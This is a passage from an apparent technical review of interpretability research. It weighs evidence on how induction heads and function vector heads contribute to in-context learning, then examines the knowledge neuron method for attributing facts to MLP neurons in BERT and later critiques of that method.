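The correlational evidence comes from an event early in training. A model's loss usually falls more and more slowly, but in every model with more than one layer it briefly fell faster again, producing a visible bump in the loss curve. The bump occurred between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens in the full-scale models, which is the first 1–2% of training for the large ones, and between 1 and 3 billion in the small models. During the bump, token-loss difference rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4, and heads with high induction scores appeared. One-layer models, which cannot form ordinary induction heads,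 showed none of these changes.

The models' predictions changed as expected from induction. On the opening of a Harry Potter novel, the models became better at completing "Dursleys" after the name had already appeared, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Something else could still have caused both changes. Olsson and colleagues suggest that models may learn at this point to combine the outputs of different layers, which would make induction heads and many other mechanisms possible. They also had only about 15 snapshots of each full-scale model, so two events could look simultaneous when they were not. Even if induction heads caused the jump, other mechanisms could have taken over later in training while the score stayed at 0.4.

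### Moving the bump

To go beyond correlation, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture. Their "smeared key" models do the work of a previous-token head directly, by mixing each key with the one before it:

$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \bigl(1-\sigma(\alpha)\bigr)\,k_{j-1}.$$

Each head learns its own number $\alpha$, and $\sigma$ converts it to a proportion between 0 and 1. With this change, a single layer is enough for induction. If induction heads cause the jump, one-layer models should now show the jump and two-layer models should show it earlier, and both predictions were correct.

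This is good evidence that access to the previous token limits when the jump can happen in small models. It doesn't show that induction heads are the only mechanism that uses this access, and a large model could contain many others.

Ablation provides the most direct evidence. In small models without MLP layers, induction heads accounted for almost all of the difference in loss between early and late tokens. The interpretation is less certain in small models with MLP layers, because MLP neurons may process the heads' output and because removing one head at a time can understate the importance of heads that do similar work. Olsson and colleagues did not ablate heads in the full-scale models, where the hypothesis is most ambitious.

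For those models they offered examples instead. One head in the 13-billion-parameter model copied random sequences but also tracked the same sentence across English, French and German. Another was tested on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3". Each line pairs a month or colour with an animal or fruit, and the number depends on which of the four combinations it is. The head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the same combination. These examples show that induction heads can have more abstract roles, but not how much the model's answers depend on them.

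The last two arguments are theoretical. A head that copies earlier continuations must help with at least some repeated text, so induction heads almost certainly contribute something in models of every size. Large models also go through the same bump as small ones, so the simplest assumption is that the cause is the same. The most compelling alternative, named by Olsson and colleagues, is that larger models form other kinds of multi-layer heads at the same moment, and that these other heads together contribute more than induction heads.

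### Function vector heads

Todd et al. and Hendel et al. independently found another candidate mechanism for few-shot learning. Some activations carry a function vector, a compact representation of the task that the examples demonstrate. Inserting the vector for antonyms into a model can make it produce an antonym even when the prompt contains no examples of antonyms. The attention heads that supply these vectors are called *function vector heads*.

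Yin and Steinhardt compared these with induction heads in 12 models: seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B. They scored each head as a function vector head in three steps:

1. Run the model on many prompts for one task, such as naming capitals, each with ten correct examples and a new question. Average the head's output over these prompts.
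2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that the prompts no longer demonstrate the task.
3. Run the model on the shuffled prompts while replacing the head's output with the average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.

In symbols, if $\tilde p$ is a shuffled prompt, $y$ the right answer and $\bar a^t$ the head's average output on task $t$, the score on that prompt is

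$$S_{\text{FV}} = P(y \mid \tilde p,\; a := \bar a^t) - P(y \mid \tilde p).$$

For example, if the model gives "Cairo" a probability of 0.10 on a shuffled prompt and 0.16 after the replacement, the head scores 0.06. The final score is an average over many tasks, with 100 prompts per task.

This score comes from an intervention, unlike the induction score. Yin and Steinhardt also tested whether the high-scoring heads carry enough information to restore accuracy on the task. They added up the average outputs of the top 2% of heads and inserted the sum about a third of the way through the network. In most models, though not in Pythia 2.8B, this recovered most of the accuracy lost by shuffling the answers.

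Induction heads and function vector heads are mostly distinct. The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function vector score did not overlap in seven of the 12 models, and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the other five. Function vector heads also tend to be in slightly later layers. However, the two scores are correlated. In most models, function vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction score, and induction heads ranked about as high for function vector score.

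### Ablation with and without exclusion

Yin and Steinhardt used 26 tasks to find function vector heads and 19 other tasks to test the effect of ablation, so the heads were not chosen for their effect on the test tasks. They ablated the top 1% to 20% of heads by replacing each head's output with its average, and compared the result with ablating the same number of random heads.

Ablating the highest-scoring function vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than ablating the highest-scoring induction heads, especially in larger models. Ablating induction heads still reduced accuracy more than ablating random heads. The gap between the effects of ablating function vector heads and induction heads narrowed as the number of ablated heads grew.

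This experiment alone can't show that induction heads drive few-shot learning, because induction scores correlate with function vector scores. Suppose that 3 of a model's 20 induction heads are also function vector heads, and that ablating all 20 lowers accuracy by 12 percentage points. If ablating the other 17 lowers it by only 2 points, and ablating 17 random heads does the same, then most of the damage depends on the 3 heads with both roles. The problem gets worse when more heads are ablated, even in models where the top 2% of heads by each score don't overlap. Function vector heads rank so high for induction that ablating the top 10% by induction score removes many of them too.

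Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the experiment with *exclusion*. They ablated the heads with the highest induction scores, except any that were among the top 2% of function vector heads, and then did the reverse. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads still reduced it substantially, and the gap between the two effects grew with model size. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, removing either kind of head had a similar effect.

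The results for token-loss difference were different. In models below 160 million parameters, removing either kind of head had little more effect than removing random heads. Above 345 million, removing induction heads had a larger effect than removing function vector heads, although the gap shrank as models grew. The earlier results are compatible with the new ones because Olsson and colleagues measured token-loss difference, which induction heads influence more, in models small enough for ablation to be practical.

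The exclusion experiment shows that large models can do without many induction heads while their strongest function vector heads remain intact. Induction heads might still be important if those function vector heads were missing, because either kind might partly make up for the other. The selection of heads also favours function vector heads to some extent, since their score already measures an effect on few-shot answers. Using separate test tasks prevents overfitting to particular tasks but doesn't remove this advantage.

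### Do function vector heads need induction heads first?

Induction heads might also matter during training, even if a finished model no longer needs them. Yin and Steinhardt examined eight snapshots of each of the seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, after about 2 billion tokens, and function vector heads appeared around step 16,000. Many of the heads that became function vector heads had high induction scores earlier, which fell as their function vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the other direction.

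They conjecture that induction is a stepping stone to the more effective mechanism. Few-shot accuracy began to improve around the time induction heads appeared, which fits this idea. The heads may instead acquire several roles, with their induction scores falling because they divide their attention among those roles. But function vector heads with low induction scores still mattered when ablated, which is hard to explain if the mechanism depends on both roles in the same head.

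Şahin and colleagues tested whether a language model must learn to copy before it can learn other tasks from context, by training one with much less reward for copying. Whenever a pair of tokens repeated an earlier pair in the context, their method, called Hapax, left the second token of the repeat out of the training loss. This excluded 31.7% of the tokens from the loss, but the model could still read them as context. They trained a model with a billion parameters this way on 41.7 billion tokens, and an ordinary model on the same text.

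At the end of training, the Hapax model's accuracy in continuing repeated random sequences was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. Learning from fewer tokens does not by itself explain the drop. After 5,000 steps, a control model trained with the same number of tokens left out at random had 93.5% accuracy, close to the ordinary model's 93.7%, while the Hapax model had 13.3%. Of the ordinary model's 128 heads, 12 reached an induction score above 0.8 at some point in training, compared with only one in the Hapax model. Six of the Hapax model's 10 highest-scoring heads lowered the probability of the token an induction head would copy.

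The Hapax model still developed few-shot learning. Over 34 abstractive tasks with five examples each, its average accuracy was 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples by chance. When Şahin and colleagues chose examples whose answers all differed from the right one, the Hapax model scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. The ordinary model had evidently gained some of its accuracy by copying answers from the examples, which always fails when the right answer isn't among them.

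The Hapax model also formed function vector heads, and they still mattered for its few-shot answers. This kind of learning therefore does not require many strong induction heads to appear abruptly, though it may require some weaker induction, since the method reduced copying without eliminating it. The main comparison used one training run per method, but two further seeds and a pair of larger models with 2.8 billion parameters gave similar results.

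Token-loss difference rose suddenly in the ordinary model but seemed to get worse during training in the Hapax model, even as the Hapax model's few-shot ability grew. When Şahin and colleagues calculated the measure only from tokens that copying could not predict, the sudden rise in the ordinary model disappeared, and the two models no longer differed significantly.

### More induction activity without better learning

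Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried the opposite intervention. They inserted snippets into the training text, each made of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 again. Other models received snippets with the second half reversed, or a mixture of both kinds. At the start of training, a snippet preceded half of the natural texts, and this share fell steadily to zero. They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, using the same amount of computation for every version of a given size.

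At the two smaller model sizes, the snippets made induction heads appear in earlier layers and in slightly greater numbers, but few-shot results were about the same as with natural text alone. At a billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text did best on a set of simple few-shot tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list. But that model also had the earlier and stronger induction heads, so its better results are not evidence that more induction activity fails to help. The snippets may also have displaced useful text, since every model trained with them was worse at predicting ordinary documents.

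Sabry and Belz then ablated the 2% of heads in each layer with the highest induction scores, and the same number of randomly chosen heads. The table shows the relative change in accuracy on the simple few-shot tasks.

| Parameters | Natural text: induction heads ablated | Natural text: random heads ablated | Forward copying added: induction heads ablated | Forward copying added: random heads ablated |
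|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

The models trained only on natural text lost more accuracy without their induction heads than the models given extra copying practice did. Sabry and Belz suggest that the extra practice produced heads that can replace each other. A high induction score in the models given that practice is therefore a poor indicator of how much a head contributes.

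The results seem to contradict the finding that induction heads matter no more than random ones, but Sabry and Belz do not describe excluding function vector heads, and Yin and Steinhardt saw the same kind of damage before they excluded them. Sabry and Belz also selected heads layer by layer. No layer had more than 24 heads, so selecting 2% meant taking one head from each layer, even from layers without a real induction head. In the natural-text model with a billion parameters, only 12 of the selected heads had a positive induction score. The smallest model improved by 17% after random ablation, which also suggests that these percentages are noisy.

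### Few-shot tasks that require copying

Few-shot accuracy can also be measured in more than one way. Bajaj and colleagues gave models another task, which combines few-shot learning with copying. Each prompt showed lists of 14 different letters, each followed by a copy of itself, and the model had to reproduce the last list. The researchers measured how often a letter in the model's answer was followed by the correct next letter.

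The instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B did this with a probability of 0.98. Ablating 50 induction heads lowered the probability to 0.28, while ablating 50 random heads lowered it only to 0.90. The same model had hardly responded in the researchers' test with a single repeated word, so examples that make the task clear can reveal a contribution that a weaker cue does not.

In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, removing 50 induction heads reduced the probability to 0, while removing 50 random heads left it at 1. But removing 100 random heads also reduced it to 0. Removing too many heads disrupts the model so much that we can no longer tell whether one kind matters more than another. Bajaj and colleagues didn't exclude function vector heads, so those heads may account for some of the effect. Still, we would expect induction heads to play a large role when the answer is a literal copy, and this doesn't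 conflict with their small role in naming capitals.

### Models with duplicated or repeated layers

The balance between the two kinds of head also depends on how a model gets its layers. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exclusion experiment on three kinds of model, the largest with about 3 billion parameters. The ordinary model had 36 layers from the start. A *grown* model began with four layers and repeatedly duplicated the middle four until it had 36, and each copy then trained separately. A *looped* model passed its activations through one block of eight layers twice, so it had the same depth with only 28 distinct layers. All three trained on the same 100 billion tokens.

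In all three models, removing function vector heads hurt few-shot performance more, and removing induction heads reduced token-loss difference more. This confirms in newer models the pattern that Yin and Steinhardt found. But when Kapl and colleagues removed more induction heads, the grown and looped models lost more on both measures than the ordinary one did. With 9% of heads removed, the damage from losing induction heads grew with position in the text. Late in the text, it exceeded the damage from losing function vector heads in the grown and looped models, but not in the ordinary one.

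The grown model may rely more on induction because duplicating layers multiplied induction heads that had formed early. Its 12 strongest induction heads all descended from four heads in the original four-layer network, and ten of the 12 came from just two of those four. Kapl and colleagues did not test this explanation. They trained only one language model of each kind at each size, so some of the difference could be chance variation between training runs.

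Their results also show that token-loss difference can be misleading by itself. During training of the 3-billion-parameter models, few-shot performance improved while token-loss difference declined, because predictions early in the text improved more than later ones. The looped model finished with a larger token-loss difference than the ordinary model because its predictions improved more over the course of a text, but they started out worse and were still worse at the end of a long text.

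### When heads in a group cancel out

A group of heads can have a small total effect either because its members do little or because they work against each other. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Han-yu Wang (2026) found heads working against each other among candidate function vector heads in three Pythia models. Each prompt showed four pairs of numbers labelled A or B according to a hidden rule, such as whether the sum was above 7, and the model had to label a fifth pair. Wang calls the heads that supported the correct label writers and those that supported the wrong one cancellers.

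Wang assigned these roles on one set of prompts and tested them on 500 others, using the difference in log-probability between the correct and the wrong label. In Pythia-410M, on one family of rules, ablating the writers lowered this difference by 0.25 nats and ablating the cancellers raised it by 0.29. Ablating both groups left it almost unchanged, but the heads still affected the model's answers, since ablating only the cancellers raised accuracy from 54.6% to 61.4%.

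Accuracy and log-probability can also move in opposite directions. On the other family of rules, ablating both groups in the same model lowered the average difference by 0.14 nats but raised accuracy by 8.4 percentage points. This can happen because a few large losses can outweigh many small gains in an average, while accuracy depends only on whether each answer is right.

The models scored not far above the 50% they would get by guessing, and the heads' roles depend on the task, since one group of cancellers supported the right answer when Wang tested it on antonyms. The results therefore don't establish that other models contain similar groups. But they mean that when a group of induction heads has no more effect than random heads, researchers should check whether some heads in the group help and others hinder.

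### How to test the contribution of induction heads

These studies suggest a procedure for anyone who wants to test a similar claim:

1. Fix the measure before choosing heads. For few-shot tasks, report extractive and abstractive tasks separately, and check whether the right answer appears among the examples. For token-loss difference, report the loss at both positions as well, because a change in either can alter the result.
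2. Score every head for both roles, using tasks that are not part of the final test. Ablate the top induction heads with and without excluding function vector heads, and do the same in reverse. The gap between the two versions shows how much of the effect depends on heads with both roles. Ablating both groups together can then show whether one had been making up for the other.
3. Compare each result with several random draws of equally many heads, preferably from the same layers. Test groups of several sizes, and disregard those so large that removing random heads also destroys the model's performance. If the total effect is small, ablate members of the group separately to see whether they cancel out.
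4. Repeat the experiment across model sizes and architectures, and across training runs where possible. Yin and Steinhardt would have found the two kinds of head about equally important for few-shot learning if they had tested only their smallest model.

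## Attributing a fact to MLP neurons: the knowledge neuron method

Induction heads reuse material from the prompt. But a language model can also complete "The capital of Ireland is" with "Dublin" when the prompt never mentions Dublin, so the answer has to come from its weights. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) proposed that a few MLP neurons, which they called *knowledge neurons*, express each such fact, and gave a procedure for finding them. They built on an earlier description of MLP layers as a kind of memory.

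### MLP layers as key-value memories

Leaving out constant terms, an MLP layer with $n$ neurons adds

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i$$

to the residual stream, where $k_i$ is neuron $i$'s reading vector and $v_i$ its writing vector. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, call $k_i$ a key and $v_i$ a value, because the sum resembles a lookup. Each key measures how well the input matches some pattern, and the layer returns a mixture of the values whose keys match. The description is still in use, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) starts from the same equation.

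To find out what the keys match, Geva's team studied a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 neurons in each MLP layer. They picked ten neurons per layer at random and retrieved the 25 training passages that activated each one most. Graduate students looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25 passages. They found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. In layers 1 to 9, the patterns were mostly superficial, such as passages ending in the word "substitutes". From layer 10 upwards, they more often concerned meaning, such as passages about television shows. The students saw only the passages that activated each neuron most, so their labels have the same weakness as image filter labels based only on the photographs that activate each filter most.

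The values were harder to interpret. Multiplying a value by the unembedding matrix ranks tokens by how much the neuron raises their logits. If the value holds what usually follows the key's pattern, its top token should be the one that came next in the passage that activated the neuron most. These tokens almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. In the upper layers, the match rate rose to only 3.5% of neurons, though this was thousands of times higher than the 0.0004% expected by chance.

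Geva and colleagues also found that single neurons seldom determined a layer's output. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top-scoring token was not the top-scoring token of any single neuron. When a neuron's top token matched the layer's, it was a common word such as "the" or "of" 60% of the time. These results give good reason to think of an MLP layer as a sum of many pattern detectors, each with some effect on the scores of tokens in the vocabulary. Dai and colleagues added the hypothesis that a handful of neurons might account for a particular fact.

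### From a fact to a set of neurons

Dai's team tested the hypothesis on BERT-base, a model from 2018 that reads the text on both sides of a blank and predicts the missing word. It has 12 layers with 3,072 MLP neurons each, or 36,864 in total. They represented a fact as a subject, a relation and an answer, such as Ireland, capital, Dublin. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take several prompts that express the fact but leave the answer blank, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". The prompts came from ParaRel, a collection of templates written by experts. The team used 34 of its relations, with 8.63 templates each on average, which gave prompts for 27,738 facts.
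2. For each prompt, score every MLP neuron by its effect on the probability of the correct answer.
3. Keep the neurons that score more than 0.2 times the highest score for that prompt.
4. Of these, keep the neurons that pass step 3 in more than a certain share of the prompts. The share starts at 70% for each relation, and moves up or down by 5 percentage points at a time until the relation's facts have between two and five neurons on average.

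If there are nine prompts and the required share is 70%, a neuron has to pass for at least seven of them. The team reasoned that different wordings of a fact should share the neurons that express it, but not those that respond to grammar or particular words.

The two cut-offs partly determine the result. Because step 3 compares each neuron with the best one, at least one neuron passes whenever any score is positive, even if the model gives the correct answer almost no probability. The code for the study, *knowledge-neurons* by Hunter-DDM, calculates scores for all the facts in a relation, not only those that BERT gets right. Step 4 fixes the average number of neurons. If a relation's facts each depended on 200 neurons with similar small effects, the procedure would raise the required share until only a few were left. So the number of knowledge neurons per fact doesn't measure how many neurons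 the model uses.

Step 2 scores neurons only at the position of the blank. A neuron's activity at the position of "Ireland" therefore cannot make it a knowledge neuron, even if an attention head then carries the neuron's output to the blank.

### Integrated gradients

The score in step 2 uses integrated gradients, a method first developed to measure how much each part of an input contributes to an output. A gradient measures how quickly the output changes when one number changes slightly. The gradient can be misleading if the output has levelled off. A neuron may have greatly raised the probability of "Dublin" by the time it reached its present activation, even though a small further change makes no difference. Integrated gradients addresses this by adding up the gradients along a path from a reference point to the actual value, as *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) describes.

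In this case the path runs from zero to the neuron's actual activation $\bar w$. If $P(w)$ is the probability of the correct answer when the activation is $w$, the score is

$$\text{Attr} = \bar w \int_0^1 P'(\alpha \bar w)\, d\alpha \;\approx\; \frac{\bar w}{20} \sum_{k=1}^{20} P'\!\left(\frac{k}{20}\bar w\right).$$

The sum on the right is the approximation that Dai and colleagues used, with 20 steps.

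Suppose a neuron's activation is 2 and $P(w) = 0.2 + 0.05w^2$. The correct answer then has a probability of 0.4. The gradient is $0.1w$, so at the actual activation it is 0.2, and multiplying it by the activation gives 0.4, as if the neuron were responsible for the whole probability. Integrating gives

$$2 \int_0^1 0.2\alpha\, d\alpha = 0.2,$$

and the 20-step approximation gives 0.21. Setting the neuron to zero lowers the probability from 0.4 to 0.2, which is also a change of 0.2.

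The two numbers always agree when only one neuron varies. By the chain rule, $\bar w P'(\alpha \bar w)$ is the derivative of $P(\alpha \bar w)$ with respect to $\alpha$, and integrating a derivative gives the difference between the end points:

$$\text{Attr} = P(\bar w) - P(0).$$

The score is then exactly the neuron's leave-one-out effect under zero ablation, and a researcher could compute it without gradients by running the model once normally and once with the neuron set to zero. It would also share zero ablation's weakness, since a value of zero can itself distort what later layers compute. For this reason, *One Mind, Many Tongues* (2024), which looks for knowledge neurons that work across languages, uses a different reference point that contains as little information as possible.

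### One neuron or a whole layer

The published formula varies one neuron and holds the others fixed, but the program almost certainly scales all the neurons in a layer together. Finding the neurons for a fact with nine prompts took 13.3 seconds on average. Varying one neuron at a time would take 36,864 neurons × 20 steps × 9 prompts, or about 6.6 million runs of the model. That is roughly 500,000 runs per second, far more than the team's V100 graphics cards could handle. Scaling a whole layer at once gives the gradients for all its neurons in one run, so the total falls to 12 layers × 20 steps × 9 prompts = 2,160 runs, or about 160 per second.

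The score of neuron $i$ is then

$$\text{Attr}_i = \bar w_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P}{\partial w_i}(\alpha \bar w_1, \ldots, \alpha \bar w_n)\, d\alpha.$$

*Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) describes a similar calculation that changes all of a layer's activations together along the path. The layer's scores then add up to the effect of setting the whole layer to zero at that position. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out that, because of this property, known as completeness, the effect of an intervention can be computed from integrated gradients. However, an individual neuron's score no longer equals its leave-one-out effect.

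Two invented cases show the difference. In both, a layer has two neurons, each with an activation of 1, and the probability $P$ of the correct answer is 0.7 with both neurons on and 0.1 with both off. In the first case, either neuron alone is enough to raise $P$ to 0.7, so $P = 0.1 + 0.6\min(w_1 + w_2, 1)$. In the second, both neurons must be on to raise $P$ at all, so $P = 0.1 + 0.6\,w_1 w_2$.

| Case | Probability with one neuron off | Leave-one-out effect of each neuron | Score of each neuron when both are scaled |
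|---|---|---|---|
| Either neuron is enough | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 |
| The answer needs both neurons | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Scaling the whole layer gives credit to neurons that duplicate each other, which ablating one neuron at a time would miss. But duplicates get the same score as neurons that are each indispensable, even though the model can lose any one duplicate without harm. The program can also still miss duplicates in different layers, because it scales only one layer at a time. A high score is therefore a reason to test a neuron by ablation, but it can't replace that test.

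### Results on BERT

Dai and colleagues compared the neurons they identified with those chosen by a baseline that scores each neuron by its activation and then applies the same two filters. They set the selected neurons' activations to zero or doubled them, and measured the relative change in the probability of the correct answer.

| Measure | Chosen by attribution | Chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|
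| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Neurons in common, two facts with the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Neurons in common, two facts with different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Change in probability when neurons are set to zero | −29.03% | −1.47% |
| Change in probability when activations are doubled | +31.17% | −1.27% |

The baseline mostly selects neurons that are active whatever the prompt is about, since nearly half of them recur in facts with a different relation. The attribution method selects far more specific neurons, but two facts with the same relation still share about 30% of them. Some of these neurons therefore seem to be tied to the relation rather than the individual fact. For example, facts about different capitals could share a neuron that raises the logits of capital cities in general.

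Most knowledge neurons were in the top layers of the network, which is also where Geva's team found that values begin to predict the next word.

The neurons behind the −29.03% change were chosen for their effect on the probability of the correct answer, and those behind the −1.47% change were not, so we would expect the first group to have a larger effect. The result still confirms that the scores identify neurons that matter when ablated together, which was not certain given how the scores are calculated. Whether the effect is specific to the fact depends on what happens to other facts. An independent reimplementation, also called *knowledge neurons*, produced similar results, with a slightly larger effect on unrelated facts.

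### What a 30% change means

If BERT gives "Dublin" a probability of 0.60, a 29% fall reduces it to 0.43. BERT's answer would still be "Dublin" if no other word had a probability above 0.40. The percentage therefore doesn't show how often the model stopped giving the correct answer, so a study that reports it should also report how often the top answer changed.

The same change in the logits can also produce very different percentage changes in probability. The correct answer's probability drops from 0.60 to 0.43 when its logit falls by about 0.7 relative to the alternatives. The table shows the effect of the same fall on answers that start with other probabilities.

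| Probability before | Probability after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.98 | −1% |
| 0.60 | 0.43 | −29% |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | −50% |

Averaging such percentages gives the most weight to facts for which the model assigns the correct answer a low probability. Reporting the change in log-odds separately for facts the model gets right and facts it gets wrong would avoid this.

The experiment shows that about four neurons out of 36,864 have a substantial effect on the answer, but not that they store the fact. On average, about 70% of the probability remains after their removal, and it must come from elsewhere in the network. A commenter on the LessWrong post *knowledge neurons in pretrained transformers* objected that the neurons don't seem to include everything the model knows about a question. We also can't tell from the change in probability what the neurons encode. The probability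 would fall in the same way whether they encoded that Dublin is the capital of Ireland, promoted the word "Dublin" in any context, or promoted the names of cities.

### Which texts activate the neurons

Dai's team also examined which texts activate the neurons. They searched the web for up to ten texts per fact that contained both the subject and the answer, and replaced the answer with a blank. As a control, they collected texts that contained the subject but not necessarily the answer, and blanked out random words. The average activation of a fact's knowledge neurons was 0.485 on the first kind of text, 0.019 on the second and −0.018 on randomly chosen texts. For neurons chosen by activation, the three averages were close, at 2.472, 2.312 and 2.244.

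The experiment uses text from outside ParaRel, so the neurons are not tied to its templates. But the two main groups of texts differ both in whether they express the fact and in which word is missing. In the first group the missing word is always the answer, while in the control it can be any word. A neuron that becomes active whenever BERT is about to predict "Dublin", or any place name, would produce the same difference in activation. A stricter control would blank out the answer in texts that mention both Dublin and Ireland without expressing the fact.

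The team gave a few examples of that kind. For the fact about Dublin, the knowledge neurons had an average activation of 5.77 on a sentence describing it as Ireland's capital and largest city, but only 1.27 on one that called it perhaps the country's most iconic destination. For the fact that Kuwait is in Asia, the average was 6.63 on a sentence about Kuwait as one of the smallest countries in Asia, and −0.59 on one about a distribution company called Noor Asia. These comparisons keep the answer the same, so they are better evidence that the relation matters, but they cover only three facts and show only the two highest and two lowest texts for each. The second Dublin sentence also had an activation well above the overall average of 0.485, although it doesn't mention that Dublin is the capital.

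### Updating a fact

If the value vectors of a few neurons hold a fact, changing those vectors should change the fact. Dai and colleagues took ten facts from each relation that BERT had learned and tried to replace each answer with another of the same type, such as one city with another. From the knowledge neurons of a fact they kept those that fewer than 10% of the relation's other facts shared. They then changed each neuron's value vector to

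$$v_i - e_{\text{old}} + 8\,e_{\text{new}},$$

where $e_{\text{old}}$ and $e_{\text{new}}$ are the embeddings of the old and new answers.

The edit changed BERT's top answer in 48.5% of cases, to the intended answer in 34.4% and to some other answer in about 14%. The same edit to an equal number of random neurons changed the answer in 4.7% of cases and never produced the intended one.

To check for side effects, the team measured perplexity, which is $e^L$, where $L$ is the average negative log-probability of the correct answers. A perplexity of 100 means that the model typically gives the correct answer a probability of 1 in 100. They report little harm to other facts. However, the edit itself can do harm, since applying it to random neurons raised perplexity by 10.1 on prompts with the same relation and by 4.3 on prompts with other relations.

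A successful edit shows that the chosen neurons can control the answer, but not that they stored the old one. If a neuron has activation $a$ on the prompt, the edit adds $a(8e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}})$ to the layer's output. BERT scores possible answers using the same word embeddings, so this directly favours the new word, whatever the neuron contributed before. The edit only requires a neuron that is active on prompts about this fact and mostly inactive elsewhere. Random neurons are a weak control because few of them will be strongly active on the prompt. A better control would edit neurons that have low attribution scores but are as active on the prompt, and as specific to it, as the chosen neurons.

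### Erasing a relation

In the second study, the team tried to erase from BERT all facts with a relation that can involve private information, such as people's places of birth. They found the knowledge neurons for these facts, took the 20 that occurred most often, and set their value vectors to zero. They measured the effect by perplexity and did not report how often BERT's answers changed.

| Erased relation | Rise in perplexity on that relation | Rise on other relations | Perplexity on that relation, before and after |
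|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 107% | 1% | 1,450 → 2,996 |
| Citizenship | 37% | 4% | 28 → 38 |
| Occupation | 128% | 4% | 2,279 → 5,202 |
| Work location | 141% | 10% | 58 → 140 |

The damage is clearly concentrated on the intended relation, which is good evidence that these neurons are specific to it. But "erasing" is too strong a word for the result. The typical probability BERT gave to a person's correct citizenship fell only from 1 in 28 to about 1 in 38. For occupations, the main problem is that there was little to erase, because BERT's typical probability for the correct answer was already below 1 in 2,000. Anyone relying on the method to protect private information would need to know whether a differently worded question could still get the answer.

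### Paraphrases as a test of generality

The procedure separates a fact from its wording only by requiring that a neuron recur across paraphrases. This can remove neurons that respond to a particular phrase, but not neurons that simply promote the answer, because every paraphrase has the same answer. The reimplementation's sample prompts for the capital of France unintentionally illustrate the problem, since they include "The Eiffel Tower is situated in ___", which is a different fact with the same answer. A neuron that recurs across all these prompts is more likely to be about Paris than about capitals. The planned improvements listed with the code include using negative examples, which express a different fact in the same way.

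The paraphrases are also narrow because they all give the subject and leave a single word blank for the answer. None reverses the question, as in "Which country has Dublin as its capital?", or requires the model to combine the fact with another. Dai and colleagues acknowledged that a model might express knowledge less directly than in such prompts, and left open whether it can use the stored fact in reasoning. Later critics pursued both weaknesses. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) questioned whether the neurons express knowledge at all. *Knowledge Localization* (2024) reported that the neurons identified for a fact can differ with its wording.

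*Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (Pan, Raj and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula and kinds of threshold to newer models, Llama and Qwen, to look for neurons that hold knowledge about social bias. The prompts were questions such as whether race influences problem-solving skills, with "Yes" or "No" as the correct answer. Amplifying the selected neurons reduced bias on several standard tests, so the method can find useful places to intervene. But the correct answer is "Yes" for two of the three types of question, so a neuron that merely favours "Yes" could score highly on both, regardless of topic.

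## Testing whether knowledge neurons store facts

Dai and colleagues showed that about four neurons can have a large effect on the probability BERT gives to a correct answer. If those neurons store the fact, the procedure that finds them should work less well on things that aren't facts, editing a fact should work best where it is stored, and different facts should have different neurons. Later researchers tested these predictions, mostly in GPT-style models that read text from left to right, and most of their results are evidence against storage in a few neurons. The best recent evidence for the role of single neurons concerns a different process, identifying the person or place a question is about.

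### Grammatical number in two neurons

Niu and colleagues applied Dai's procedure to grammar. English requires "those horses" rather than "that horses", which is a rule of the language, not a fact about the world. They took 1,000 sentences in which a determiner ("this", "that", "these" or "those") stands next to a noun. The sentences came from BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical feature, and contained 283 combinations of determiner and noun. The researchers put each combination into all 1,000 sentences and searched BERT for the neurons responsible for predicting the determiner, using the same score and thresholds as Dai's team.

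One neuron, in the tenth layer, appeared in the results for every combination with "these" or "those". Another, in the eleventh, appeared for 93% of combinations with "this" and 75% with "that". Neither appeared for combinations of the opposite grammatical number. Setting the plural neuron to zero also lowered the probability of plural words not used in the search, such as "both" and "several", and raised the probability of most singular words.

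The thresholds force the procedure to return a few neurons, so Niu and colleagues added a measure that doesn't depend on them. They scaled the scores from each of $n$ prompts to a vector of length 1, put the vectors side by side in a matrix and computed

$$R^2 = \frac{\sigma_1^2 - 1}{n - 1},$$

where $\sigma_1$ is the matrix's largest singular value. The result is 1 if all the prompts give the same pattern of scores and 0 if the patterns are at right angles to each other. Grammatical agreement and the facts in ParaRel gave values in the same range, and the neurons for both were in BERT's top layers.

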